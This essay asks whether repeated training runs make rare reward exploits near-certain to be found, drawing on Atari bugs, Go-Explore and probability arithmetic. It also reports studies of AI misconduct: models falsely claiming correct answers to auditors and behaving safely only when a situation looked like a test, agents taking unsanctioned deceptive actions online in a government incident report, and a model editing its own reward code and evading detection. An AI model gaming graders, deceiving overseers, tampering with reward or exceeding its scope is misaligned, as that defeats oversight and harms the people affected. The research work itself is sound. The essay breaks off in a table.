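# Do many training runs make rare exploits certain to be found?

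## An Atari bug that one training run found and others missed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-reward behaviour more frequent. The reward only approximates what the designer wants, so a program can earn it without doing what the designer intended. An exploit, often called a "reward hack" in the literature, is behaviour that does this through a flaw in the task, the grader or the software.

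Some exploits are easy to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, in which many of the high-scoring agents (programs that act) learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly, because this raised their score. Other exploits appear in one training run but not in the next, even when the two runs differ only by chance. An early and well-documented example comes from Q\*bert, a 1980s video game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube and avoiding enemies. The next level begins when the whole pyramid has changed colour.

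In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter tested whether a very simple training method from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI had published the year before. They were not looking for bugs. Both methods are evolution strategies, which improve a program by random variation and selection. The program here was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights (adjustable numbers). It took in the last few screen images and put out a joystick move. Such a rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy.

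The simple method, which the Freiburg team called canonical, repeats one cycle:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add a little random noise to the weights of each.
2. Let every copy play one game and record its score.
3. Sort the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Average the noise of those 50, giving more weight to the higher ranks, and shift the current network by that average.

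A thousand cycles take 798,000 games, and the runs completed up to a few thousand cycles. The copy ranked *i* is weighted in proportion to log(50.5) − log(*i*), so the best copy supplies about 8% of the shift and the fiftieth about 0.02%. Only rank matters, so a copy that comes first with a million points moves the network no further than one that comes first with 9,000. The network is therefore unlikely to learn anything from one freak game unless the noise behind it keeps producing high scores in later cycles.

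Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried both methods on eight Atari games, with three training runs per method and game. Each run had 400 processors for ten hours. They saved an early version of each network after two hours (or after a billion frames of play, if that came sooner), and they tested each saved network in 30 games. Every test game began with up to 30 idle moves, a random number of them, so that the games would not all unfold in the same way. These are the average scores in Q\*bert, with the three runs sorted from best to worst in each cell:

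| Method | Early version | After ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's, as rebuilt in Freiburg | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

One run's final score was nearly sixteen times the next best. No canonical run had an early score above 8,000, so whatever raised the winning run's score took effect later.

When the team watched the games, they saw two exploits. In one, the character waits at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy called Coily is right beside it, then jumps off. Coily follows and dies, which earns points, and the cycle starts again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that the character lost a life each time and earned enough points to win it back. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) instead say that the game has a bug, already known at the time, and does not count the jump as a lost life. Their paper, *The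 Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, is a collection of anecdotes, and its many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter.

The second exploit produced the huge score. The network completes the first level, then the character hops around seemingly at random, and the game fails to advance. The platforms blink and the score rises by close to a million points before the limit of 100,000 frames ends the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. According to Lehman and colleagues, the best earlier score was around 24,000, and the game's own counter, which goes no higher than 99,999, rolled over many times.

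Even the network that had learned this trick could not do it reliably. With the same weights but slightly different openings, it reached the blinking platforms in 8 of its 30 test games and scored low in the other 22. Eight scores of about 980,000 points contribute about 261,000 to a 30-game average, which is consistent with the network's average score. The best run of OpenAI's method scored exactly 12,775 in all 30 of its games.

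### Players who had met the bug without using it

The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered the tricks. Retro-gaming enthusiasts disputed that within days. In an AtariAge thread started by mckafka99 (2018), FujiSkunk recalled often triggering the same bug years earlier by tugging at the joystick while the game was adding up the end-of-level bonus. He always died before he could use it, and he did not think he had ever noticed the extra points. Another player reported reproducing the bug on his own console and posted a video. If the video is genuine, it rules out the suspicion that the researchers' emulator caused the bug.

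Another thread, started by LS650 (2018), contains one more report of the bug on real hardware and a 2020 theory of its cause. On this theory, Coily sometimes moves two squares at once. If he does so from just above the bottom row as the level ends, he lands in a row that does not exist, and his position keeps overwriting the timer that should end the bonus countdown. The theory's author had not tested it. None of these posts is strong evidence, but the theory would at least explain why the bug is rare, since several things have to happen at the right moment.

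FujiSkunk ran into the bug many times but learned nothing from it, because he did not connect it with the points. A training run can also stumble on a flaw once and never learn from the reward to repeat it. The relevant quantity is therefore the per-run chance, the probability that one run both encounters and learns a given exploit.

### What one find in three runs says

One of the three canonical runs learned to use the blinking platforms, so the natural estimate of the per-run chance is one third, but three runs are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true chance were 0.8%, at least one of three runs would find the exploit only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 91%, no more than one of the three would find it about 2.5% of the time. These two values are the ends of the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the result does not count strongly against. The exploit could therefore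 be one that runs rarely find or one that most runs find.

By the same arithmetic, missing the bug in all three runs is compatible with any chance of finding it up to about 71% per run, so the Q\*bert scores are no evidence that the canonical method is better at finding it than OpenAI's.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained more networks than the table shows. Before settling on 50 surviving copies per cycle, they tried six values between 10 and 400 with three runs each, for a total of eighteen canonical runs on Q\*bert. They plotted the final scores but didn't state how many runs hit the bug. If one in eighteen did, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.1% to 27%, but this assumes that all six settings had the same chance of hitting it, and the team found that the best setting differed from game to game.

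*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search method that returns to promising situations it has already reached and tries random moves from there. Its developers ran it 100 times on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for being hard to explore. Within 1.2 billion frames per run, 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring sequence of moves used a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", which keeps the character in a room where gems worth 1,000 points continue to appear. Fifty-one out of 100 runs puts the per-run chance between about 41% and 61% for that method and that amount of search, so the exploit was not rare in this setting.

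Seven years later, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a previously undocumented bug in another room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the character loses a key and receives a reward. A key in the first room reappears after a while, so the character can fetch it and collect the reward again indefinitely. Researchers had by then used the game to test exploration for years. Either the earlier searches missed the bug, or somebody saw it and did not write it down.

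Something similar may be true of Q\*bert. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), published four months before the Freiburg result, lists a Q\*bert score of 572,510 for one variant of its agent and 26,646 for another that differed only in the error formula it minimised. The larger score is far above the record of about 24,000 that Lehman and colleagues cite. The blinking platforms would explain it, but so might the baiting loop, which also gives unlimited points, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

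Clear evidence that a later reinforcement-learning agent found the bug is hard to find, and score tables are an unreliable way to check. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in Asterix, the emulator penalized the agent a million points whenever the score reached a million, so near-perfect play appeared in the results as a random number between zero and a million. *Let's Play Again* (2019) comes closer to the data needed, with ten separately trained networks on each of five Atari games and 100 games played per network. Its Q\*bert scores fell into two clusters, which could be the result of a half-reliable exploit or of many other causes.

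### Runs, seeds and recipes

A training run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point with given settings. A rollout is one attempt at a task, in training or in use. A single Freiburg run contained hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, in this case the noise and the openings. The recipe is everything else that defines a run: the starting model, the algorithm, the tasks and their order, and the settings. The three canonical runs in the table used the same recipe with different seeds. The eighteen runs covered six recipes.

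Evolution strategies are no longer the typical case. Developers of language models often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that beat the group's average and discourages the rest. The standard version weights each answer by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in eight gets past the grader by an exploit and earns 1, while the other seven fail and earn 0. The average is 0.125, so the exploit gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If no answer uses the exploit, all eight earn 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce a rare exploit, but only after the model happens to produce it.

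Runs of this kind are expensive, and few teams repeat them often enough to measure anything rare. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, calculates how many seeds a team needs to support a claimed improvement. With a typical spread of 0.05 in scores between seeds, a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds and a gain of two points takes about 99. "Almost nobody runs a hundred seeds," the guide notes. It also warns against using the variation in score from step to step within one run as an estimate of the spread between runs.

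That warning also applies to exploits, because there are three different things to count. The first is the number of attempts within a run. The canonical method played 798 games per cycle, and each was a chance to find the blinking platforms by accident. But the games were closely related, because slight variations of the same network played all of them. A run that had settled into another way of playing could go through many thousands of games without coming near the bug, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed both methods getting stuck for long periods in locally good policies.

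In the Freiburg table, one of three runs found the bug. Each new run makes fresh random choices, so if runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty as their number grows. But runs with much the same recipe may not be independent, because they may all tend to miss the same exploits.

Once a developer releases a model, many copies with the same weights run side by side, and the 30 test games resemble this on a small scale. The lucky network reached the bug in about a quarter of its games, so a thousand copies of it would have reached it hundreds of times. A thousand copies of the network that averaged 5,137 would all have used a policy that had not learned the trick, though some might still have reached the bug by accident, as FujiSkunk did. Copying a network adds rollouts but no training runs, and a copy with fixed weights doesn't learn from an accidental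 discovery unless somebody feeds the result back into training.

A single success can also matter more when a model is deployed. The Freiburg team reported its best run as a curiosity. A company that trains several models and releases the one with the highest score would pick the same run, possibly without knowing where the score came from. The other two runs would then not affect what users receive.

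Suppose a developer trains a model a few times, finds no sign of some exploit, and concludes that the chance of finding it in any one run is low. Many laboratories are training on similar tasks with different seeds and settings, and they release many copies of their models. If even one run finds the exploit, selection can favour it and copying can spread it. Is the low chance per run still reassuring?

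## The case that many runs make discovery nearly certain

One answer is no, because enough runs turn even a very unlikely discovery into a likely one. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Each run has some chance, however small, of finding and learning the exploit.
2. Developers make many runs and will go on making them.
3. The runs are largely independent, so a miss in one does not make a miss in the next any more likely.
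4. One success anywhere is enough.
5. The success survives, because it scores well and developers keep what scores well.

If all five hold, some run will almost certainly find the exploit, and the model that learned it will stay in use.

This version of the argument combines parts that different writers have defended separately. The researcher Ajeya Cotra comes close to it in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, the notes to a 2022 essay on how AI systems might take over. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a very capable model called Alex by rewarding it on a wide variety of tasks. The reward passes through ordinary computers, so Alex could raise it by altering the record of its actions or the software in which evaluators enter their scores. Cotra considers this more speculative than subtler ways of misleading the evaluators. Opportunities may be rare, and people would punish the tampering if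 they noticed it. But she argues that if Alex tried it even once, as an experiment, the action "would be self-reinforcing", because it would earn a high reward and the next update would strengthen whatever had led Alex to try it. A later penalty might only teach Alex to avoid tampering that people could catch.

Cotra's argument supports premises 4 and 5 within a single run. She does not consider how many runs there will be or what happens when many companies each train their own Alex. Extending the argument to many runs requires some probability theory.

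### How a small chance adds up

Call the per-run chance p and the number of runs N. A single run misses the exploit with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all N runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an exploit that one run in a thousand finds, the formula gives:

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one find |
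|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an exploit, a thousand runs produce one find on average. Some batches of a thousand contain two or three finds and 37% contain none, so the chance of at least one find is 63%. When the chance per run, p, is small, this figure depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of finds in N runs. A million runs therefore also have a 63% chance of finding a one-in-a-million exploit. Reaching 95% takes about three expected finds, however rare the exploit.

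The same formula applies to the attempts inside one run. Suppose a run makes a million attempts, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of encountering the exploit. About one run in a thousand will encounter it. The per-run chance of learning the exploit is lower if some of those runs fail to learn from the encounter.

Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs in one respect, because some runs can have no chance of finding the exploit as long as others make up for them. If the chances differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), and for a given average, the result is lowest when all the chances are equal. For example, if one run in a thousand is certain to find the exploit and the other 999 cannot, the average chance is one in a thousand and the chance of a find is 100%, compared with 63% if every run has a one in a thousand chance. A few unusual training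 set-ups could therefore be enough to make discovery nearly certain.

In another respect, premise 1 is too weak, because a nonzero chance in every run does not guarantee that the overall chance of discovery approaches certainty. Suppose developers make 1,000 runs a year, and the chance of finding the exploit in each run starts at 0.0005 and halves every year as they improve their graders. The expected number of finds is a half in the first year, a quarter in the second, and so on, for a total of one over all future years. The chance that anyone ever finds the exploit therefore levels off at about 63%, even though every run has some chance of finding it. For discovery to become nearly certain, the expected number of finds has to keep growing without levelling off, which means that the flaw has to remain unfixed and reachable.

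How long discovery takes depends on how many training runs happen each year. If each run has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the exploit and there are 200 runs a year, the probability that at least one has found it passes 50% after about three and a half years and 95% after about fifteen. Many training tasks will not stay in use for fifteen years, and retiring a task also removes its flaws.

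Premise 2 is much easier to defend for deployed copies than for training runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the formula with unequal chances to the queries users send to a released model, since each query has its own probability of producing some unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They call the result the aggregate risk. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models process billions a day, so an output that never occurred in testing can become routine in use. For the most serious harms, one bad output may be enough, as premise 4 requires.

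Large models go through far fewer full training runs than queries. If only twenty runs ever face a particular flaw, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, so the low per-run chance is reassuring. The argument is more convincing if we also count small experimental runs, but those runs must face the same flaw and have a comparable chance of learning to use it.

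### What a clean record rules out

The calculation can also give an upper limit on the per-run chance of an exploit that has never been seen. Suppose one laboratory has trained a model thirty times without seeing a certain exploit. If the chance of seeing it in each run is p, the probability of thirty misses in a row is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.095. At 95% confidence, the thirty runs therefore rule out a per-run chance above about 9.5%, but they don't rule out a lower one.

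Doctors have long faced the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for surgeons. After n operations without the complication, for n above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n. A surgeon with 300 such operations can claim a risk below 1%, but not zero. For thirty training runs without the exploit, the rule gives 10%, close to the exact figure.

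Now suppose the true chance is 1% per run. The laboratory would miss the exploit in all thirty runs 74% of the time, but a thousand independent runs elsewhere would find it with a probability above 99.99%. The laboratory could therefore test honestly and competently and still learn almost nothing about what other people's runs will find.

A thousand further runs elsewhere have at most a 5% chance of finding the exploit only if the per-run chance is below about 0.00005. To rule out a higher per-run chance with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need about 58,000 runs that don't find the exploit, which is 58 times as many as everyone else combined.

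None of this is evidence that the exploit will be found. The 9.5% is the highest chance that thirty misses leave possible, not an estimate of the true chance. A flaw that no run could ever reach would produce the same record. Predicting a discovery requires a reason to think the chance is above some minimum, and there is no such reason in a record of misses.

Once a model has finished training, testers can measure how likely it is to give a harmful answer even if none appears in the test, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each query in a small test set. They used the ten highest values to fit a curve for how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, then extended the curve to a much larger number. When they tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 900 queries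 to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

This method requires measuring how close each training run came to learning the exploit. A developer who records only whether each run ended up using it can't distinguish thirty runs that nearly learned it from thirty that never came close.

### Exploits that turned up by chance

People who believe the argument can point to a long history of unexpected finds. For their collection of anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that improves programs or simulated creatures by variation and selection. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, many of them about exploits:

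- In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.
- In a class competition the same year, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by moving absurdly far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their picture of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.
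- A system for repairing faulty software had to make a sorting program pass its tests. It made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In another software experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave every program in the population a perfect score. This is an extreme case of premise 4, since one success changed the outcome for all of them.

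The stories also suggest that closing one loophole often leaves others open. When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first measured the highest point reached by a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked their foot into the air as they toppled over. When a team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, its first solutions put all the atoms at the same point in space. After physicists corrected the energy model, the next solutions broke a different physical law. Each remaining flaw adds another chance of discovery, so the case for near-certain discovery is stronger for *some* exploit in a task than for one particular exploit.

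But the collection is weaker evidence about *rare* exploits. Feldt's suspiciously good solutions appeared almost immediately. In the video game NERO, simulated robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. These exploits probably had a high chance of appearing in any given run, and finding them did not require many runs. Krcah's towers support the argument better because they appeared only occasionally.

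More recent experiments show what can happen after a model encounters an exploit by chance. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, a 2026 account of work by Pin-Yu Chen's team, describes four training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, but an auditor checked only some of the reports. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim they were right whether or not they were. In another task, harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles, and the models learned to use the style as a cue to behave safely in what looked like a test and unsafely elsewhere.

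In both of these tasks, according to IBM Research, the models came across the exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more and more. To see why in the self-grading task, suppose a false claim of success earned one point when nobody checked it and lost one point when somebody did. Lying would then gain points on average whenever auditors checked fewer than half of the claims. A third task, by contrast, rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, so the shortcut earned rewards from the beginning and the models did not have to stumble on it.

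These results support the second half of premise 1, that a run that encounters an exploit will often learn it. They provide little evidence of how often runs encounter exploits, because the researchers planted the loopholes and the account does not include the number of runs. The models also exploited the loopholes consistently, and if nearly every run learns an exploit, finding it does not take many runs.

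### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cyber-security challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and some of these actions involved deception. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

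Ten in 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, 27 independent runs would give a 90% chance of at least one such case. Somebody who stopped after five runs would have a 65% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The overall rate conceals large differences between the seven models, however:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Runs needed for a 90% chance at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10 |
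| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 80 |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | no estimate |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 27 |

The 44 clean runs of the other five models do not show that those models are safe in this respect, because by the same reverse calculation as before, their average rate could be as high as about 6.6%.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The figure of 27 also assumes that the runs were independent, but some later agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents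 had left behind.

Each of these was an attempt by a model that had already finished training, so the count is of rollouts, not training runs. Since the most serious attempts failed, they are better evidence that agents search for unintended routes than that agents find exploits that work. The count does show that a behaviour can be absent from most attempts and still be very likely to appear at least once in a few dozen. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

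### The missing denominator

Most other evidence for the argument is a list of finds without the total number of runs, and researchers rarely write up runs that discover nothing unusual. The 32 stories in the digital-evolution collection would mean that such surprises are common if they came from 64 experiments, but the rate would be only one in 10,000 if they came from 320,000.

Nobody knows how often researchers encounter such surprises, and Lehman and colleagues give several reasons. Papers usually present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often penalise authors who don't. Many exploits go unreported because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and start again. Others are lost when the people who remember them retire. The collection's organisers suggested a survey to measure how common the surprises are, but left it to future work.

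One of their stories does include a count of repeated runs. In Avida, a system of self-copying programs, the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal evolved in about half of the replicate populations. The researchers had set out to study how that ability evolves, so they had a reason to record the populations in which it did not. When a bug is unknown, nobody has that reason to count the runs that fail to find it.

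A defender of the argument can reply that the missing denominator matters less than it seems, because the conclusion depends on pN, the expected number of finds across all runs, and the number of actual finds estimates pN directly. If researchers worldwide have found dozens of exploits, then the runs as a whole do produce exploits, whether it took hundreds of runs or millions. The denominator does matter for predicting what a developer's next thirty runs will do, or when somebody will find a particular flaw.

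This reply supports the claim that many runs find *some* exploits, but not the claim that they will find any given rare one. We also don't know how many flaws there were to find, because the collection includes only exploits that somebody found. If the software behind those 32 stories contained fifty exploitable flaws, search uncovered most of them. If it contained fifty thousand, almost all of them went unfound through decades of experiments, and the typical rare exploit is still undiscovered.

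## The case that an unfound exploit is hard to find

An exploit that many runs have failed to find is probably hard to find. Suppose a set of tasks contains fifty easy exploits, each with a 1% chance of being found in any run, and fifty hard ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance. After a thousand independent runs, each easy exploit has a 0.004% chance of still being unfound, and each hard one has a 99.9% chance. An exploit still unfound at that point is about 23,000 times more likely to be hard than easy, and the next thousand runs have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

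Thirty runs at one laboratory that miss an exploit rule out very little, but years of misses by everyone who trains on the same task are fairly good evidence that each run has only a tiny chance of finding it. This inference assumes that some flaws are very hard to find and that future runs will search in much the same way as past ones.

### Training reinforces only what a model has tried

The first assumption follows from how training works. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so a reward for something the model never does has no effect.

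A robot learning to put rubbish in a bin might be rewarded by a person who watches it and presses a button. The robot could get far more reward by pressing the button itself. But unless it does so during training, that larger reward has no effect on the updates, which only strengthen habits such as looking for rubbish and picking it up.

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up with the best possible policy for its reward, which here would mean pressing the button, but only if it tries every action in every situation or already knows what each would lead to. A real robot that tried everything would soon wreck itself. No developer's training run comes close to meeting the condition, so the theorems give no reason to expect a run to find every exploit.

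A bolder version of the argument says that a capable system might understand the button and still not want to press it, because it foresees that pressing it would change its goals, much as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Whether or not that is right, it applies only to systems that might pursue reward for its own sake. A language model that writes the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem is exploiting a flaw, but it need not care about reward. Models do this often, which is consistent with the bolder version.

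The basic point about untried actions applies to every exploit, but only as long as the model hasn't tried it. The point doesn't establish how often a model will try something, and it is compatible with Cotra's scenario, in which Alex tampers once as an experiment and the reward makes it more likely to tamper again. Defenders of the argument accept this and recommend keeping the button out of the system's reach early in training.

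A language model has read about rewards, graders and cheating before its reinforcement learning begins. This weakens an argument some people used to make, that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. The argument is plausible for a robot that starts from random weights.

### Ten exact moves

Some exploits could be practically impossible to find by accident. An Atari joystick has nine positions, each with the fire button pressed or not, which makes 18 possible actions. Suppose an exploit requires ten specific actions in a row. A searcher that picks every action at random gets all ten right with probability 1/18^10, or about one in 3.6 trillion. A billion tries would have about a 0.03% chance of finding the exploit.

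Adding runs helps little when the odds are this low. A Freiburg run of a thousand cycles played 798,000 games. If each game offered one chance to make the ten moves, and the moves were random, we would expect one find in about 4.5 million such runs. Each extra move multiplies that number by 18. Even if the world's total search doubled every year, an eleven-move exploit would take about four years longer to find than a ten-move one.

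The figures hold only if one sequence works and it has to start at one particular moment. If the ten moves work at any point in a game of a thousand moves, each game offers about a thousand chances, and the number of runs needed falls from 4.5 million to about 4,500. If a thousand different sequences also trigger the same bug, the number falls by another factor of a thousand, to about five. The Q\*bert bug may have been like this. The network that used it seemed to hop around at random, so the exact moves can't have mattered much.

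A reward along the way also makes the exploit much easier to find. Suppose the first five correct moves earn a few points. Five random moves are all correct about once in 1.9 million tries, and the searcher then learns from the reward to repeat them. Finding the remaining five takes about another 1.9 million tries. The whole search takes about 3.8 million tries on average instead of 3.6 trillion, so a billion tries are more than enough.

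Such a reward helps only if the actions that earn it lead toward the exploit. If they lead elsewhere, training will reinforce them and make the exploit harder to find.

Prior knowledge shortens the search even without a halfway reward. A searcher that knows enough to pick the right move half of the time gets all ten right once in 1,024 tries. Language models are an extreme case. A model that chose each fragment of text at random from 100,000 possibilities would produce a particular five-fragment command once in 10^25 tries. But a model that has read a lot of code might, on its first attempt, write a command that ends a program before its tests run.

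### A bug that no earlier agent could reach

The second assumption, that future runs will search like past ones, is easier to attack. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score rolls over when it passes one million. As in Asterix, the emulator counted this as a penalty of a million points. The bug had no effect for years because no agent had scored close to a million. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the best earlier average as 11,618 points under the standard test conditions.

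They ran into the bug because a version of Go-Explore that was given some information about the game, such as the player's room and position, played well enough to reach it. After they patched the emulator, that version's trained policies averaged about 1.7 million points. The overflow was not an exploit, because it lowered the score, and an agent trained without the patch would have learned to stop short of a million. But if a flaw at the same point had raised the score, no earlier agent would have found it either, no matter how many seeds its developers had run.

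Go-Explore gets further because it doesn't need a reward halfway. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, and the basic version groups situations whose screens look alike when shrunk to a small, coarse image. It picks one from the archive, restores the game to that exact moment, plays 100 random actions and adds anything new to the archive. If the screen looks different after the first five of our ten moves, Go-Explore saves that point and can start from there, which brings the number of tries back down from trillions to millions.

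Even its random play favors some sequences over others, because at each step it repeats the previous action with a probability of 95%. It therefore holds the joystick in one particular direction for ten moves about 3.5% of the time, compared with once in 3.6 trillion for a searcher that picks each move independently. Sequences that change direction at every move become even rarer than they would be for that searcher.

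A test with a simulated robot arm gives a cleaner comparison of search methods, this time for a task that the robot was supposed to do. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, and it got no reward until the object was in the right place:

| Method | Runs | Frames per run | Runs that found a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard policy-gradient method | 20 | 1 billion | 0 |
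| PPO with a bonus for rarely visited situations | 40 | 2 billion | 0 |
| Go-Explore's search phase | 200 | 20 million | 200 |

The first two methods used 100 billion frames in total and found nothing, while Go-Explore used 4 billion and succeeded every time. Someone who had seen only the 60 failures would reasonably have concluded that the reward was close to unreachable, and for those two methods it may have been. The comparison favours Go-Explore in one respect, because it could restore the simulator to an earlier state, which is often possible in training but not in the physical world.

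Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of the runs that failed with the bonus. The arm had closed its gripper around the object in all of them, but in 18 it had done so at most a tenth as often as it had touched the object. They think the random actions PPO uses to explore kept knocking the arm off course before it could repeat the grasp. An exploit can be hard to learn for the same reason, even when runs happen to find its first steps.

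### How rare was reward tampering?

The strongest-looking evidence that language models rarely find serious exploits comes from a 2024 experiment with Claude 2 models, which are now several generations old. Anthropic researchers trained the models on a series of tasks with increasingly blatant loopholes. In an early task, a model could earn reward by flattering the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models on a task that was not part of the training. They asked the model how many training episodes there had been so far and gave it access to what looked like the code for its own reward.

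In 32,768 trials, a model that had gone through the whole series edited the reward code 45 times. In seven of those trials, it also got past the test meant to detect such edits. The researchers summarized the rate as at most one in 1,000, although it was about 1.4 in 1,000. A model without the special training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

Readers of the published transcripts disagreed about what the 45 cases meant. The reward code always returned −10, which is useless for training, and the model often remarked on this, changed the code and told the user. One reader judged that 14 of the 25 cases he reviewed showed a bad motive, but that in only six was the motive clearly bad and the edit also kept from the user. He suggested cutting the reported rate to between a quarter and a half of its value. A member of the research team replied that the model was only supposed to count episodes,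 so rewriting the reward code was objectionable whatever the motive. The team agreed that the paper should have described the harmless-looking cases and added a discussion of them.

One critic found the result very encouraging, because even a series of tasks designed to lead to tampering had produced almost none. Another reader argued that the exact rate hardly mattered, because a behaviour that earns reward only has to occur often enough to appear during training. He guessed that one case in a million attempts might be enough. He still took little from the experiment, because he thought developers were unlikely to give a model access to its real reward code. A third replied that nobody knows what rate is enough, so a higher rate should still cause more concern.

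The argument about the threshold seems right for discovery during training. Suppose someone had then trained the model on this last task with GRPO, in groups of eight answers. At 45 cases in 32,768 trials, about one group in 90 would contain an edit to the reward code, or about one in 600 if only the seven undetected edits count. A large run would include many such groups, and GRPO would give the edit a large weight in each. The model's motive would not matter, because an edit that raises the reward gets the same reward whether the model meant to cheat or to fix a bug.

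Even the model without special training, which made no edits in 100,000 trials, could have a true rate of up to three in 100,000 by the surgeons' rule. At that rate, a run with a million attempts would contain about thirty edits. The experiment does support the other side on one point, because the special training seems to have acted like a reward for getting partway to the behaviour. Without that training, the behaviour was at least 45 times rarer.

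### Language models that had to be taught

Later attempts to make exploits appear during reinforcement learning have had very mixed results. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The easiest exploit requires only a particular string in a comment, and every problem includes a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

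EleutherAI mainly trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. The team varied the settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs let the models respond to feedback on a first attempt. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. No run within the team's budget reached a high rate of exploiting. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the measured rate rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that rate was an overestimate, because many of the programs counted as exploits were honest but faulty attempts that passed weak tests.

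A second experiment suggests that these exploits were not hard to find. EleutherAI trained several models of different sizes on worked examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b each found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. The two were about equally able to find exploits but differed greatly in propensity, which is how often a model produces an exploit before training has rewarded it.

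Other researchers have also given their models a head start. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to exploit coding tasks. They told the model about the exploits in advance, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with open models. Their tasks had three known exploits, and the prompts described these but asked the model not to use them. The results depended on how the models had got the information:

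| Source of information | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS, 20b and 120b |
|---|---|---|
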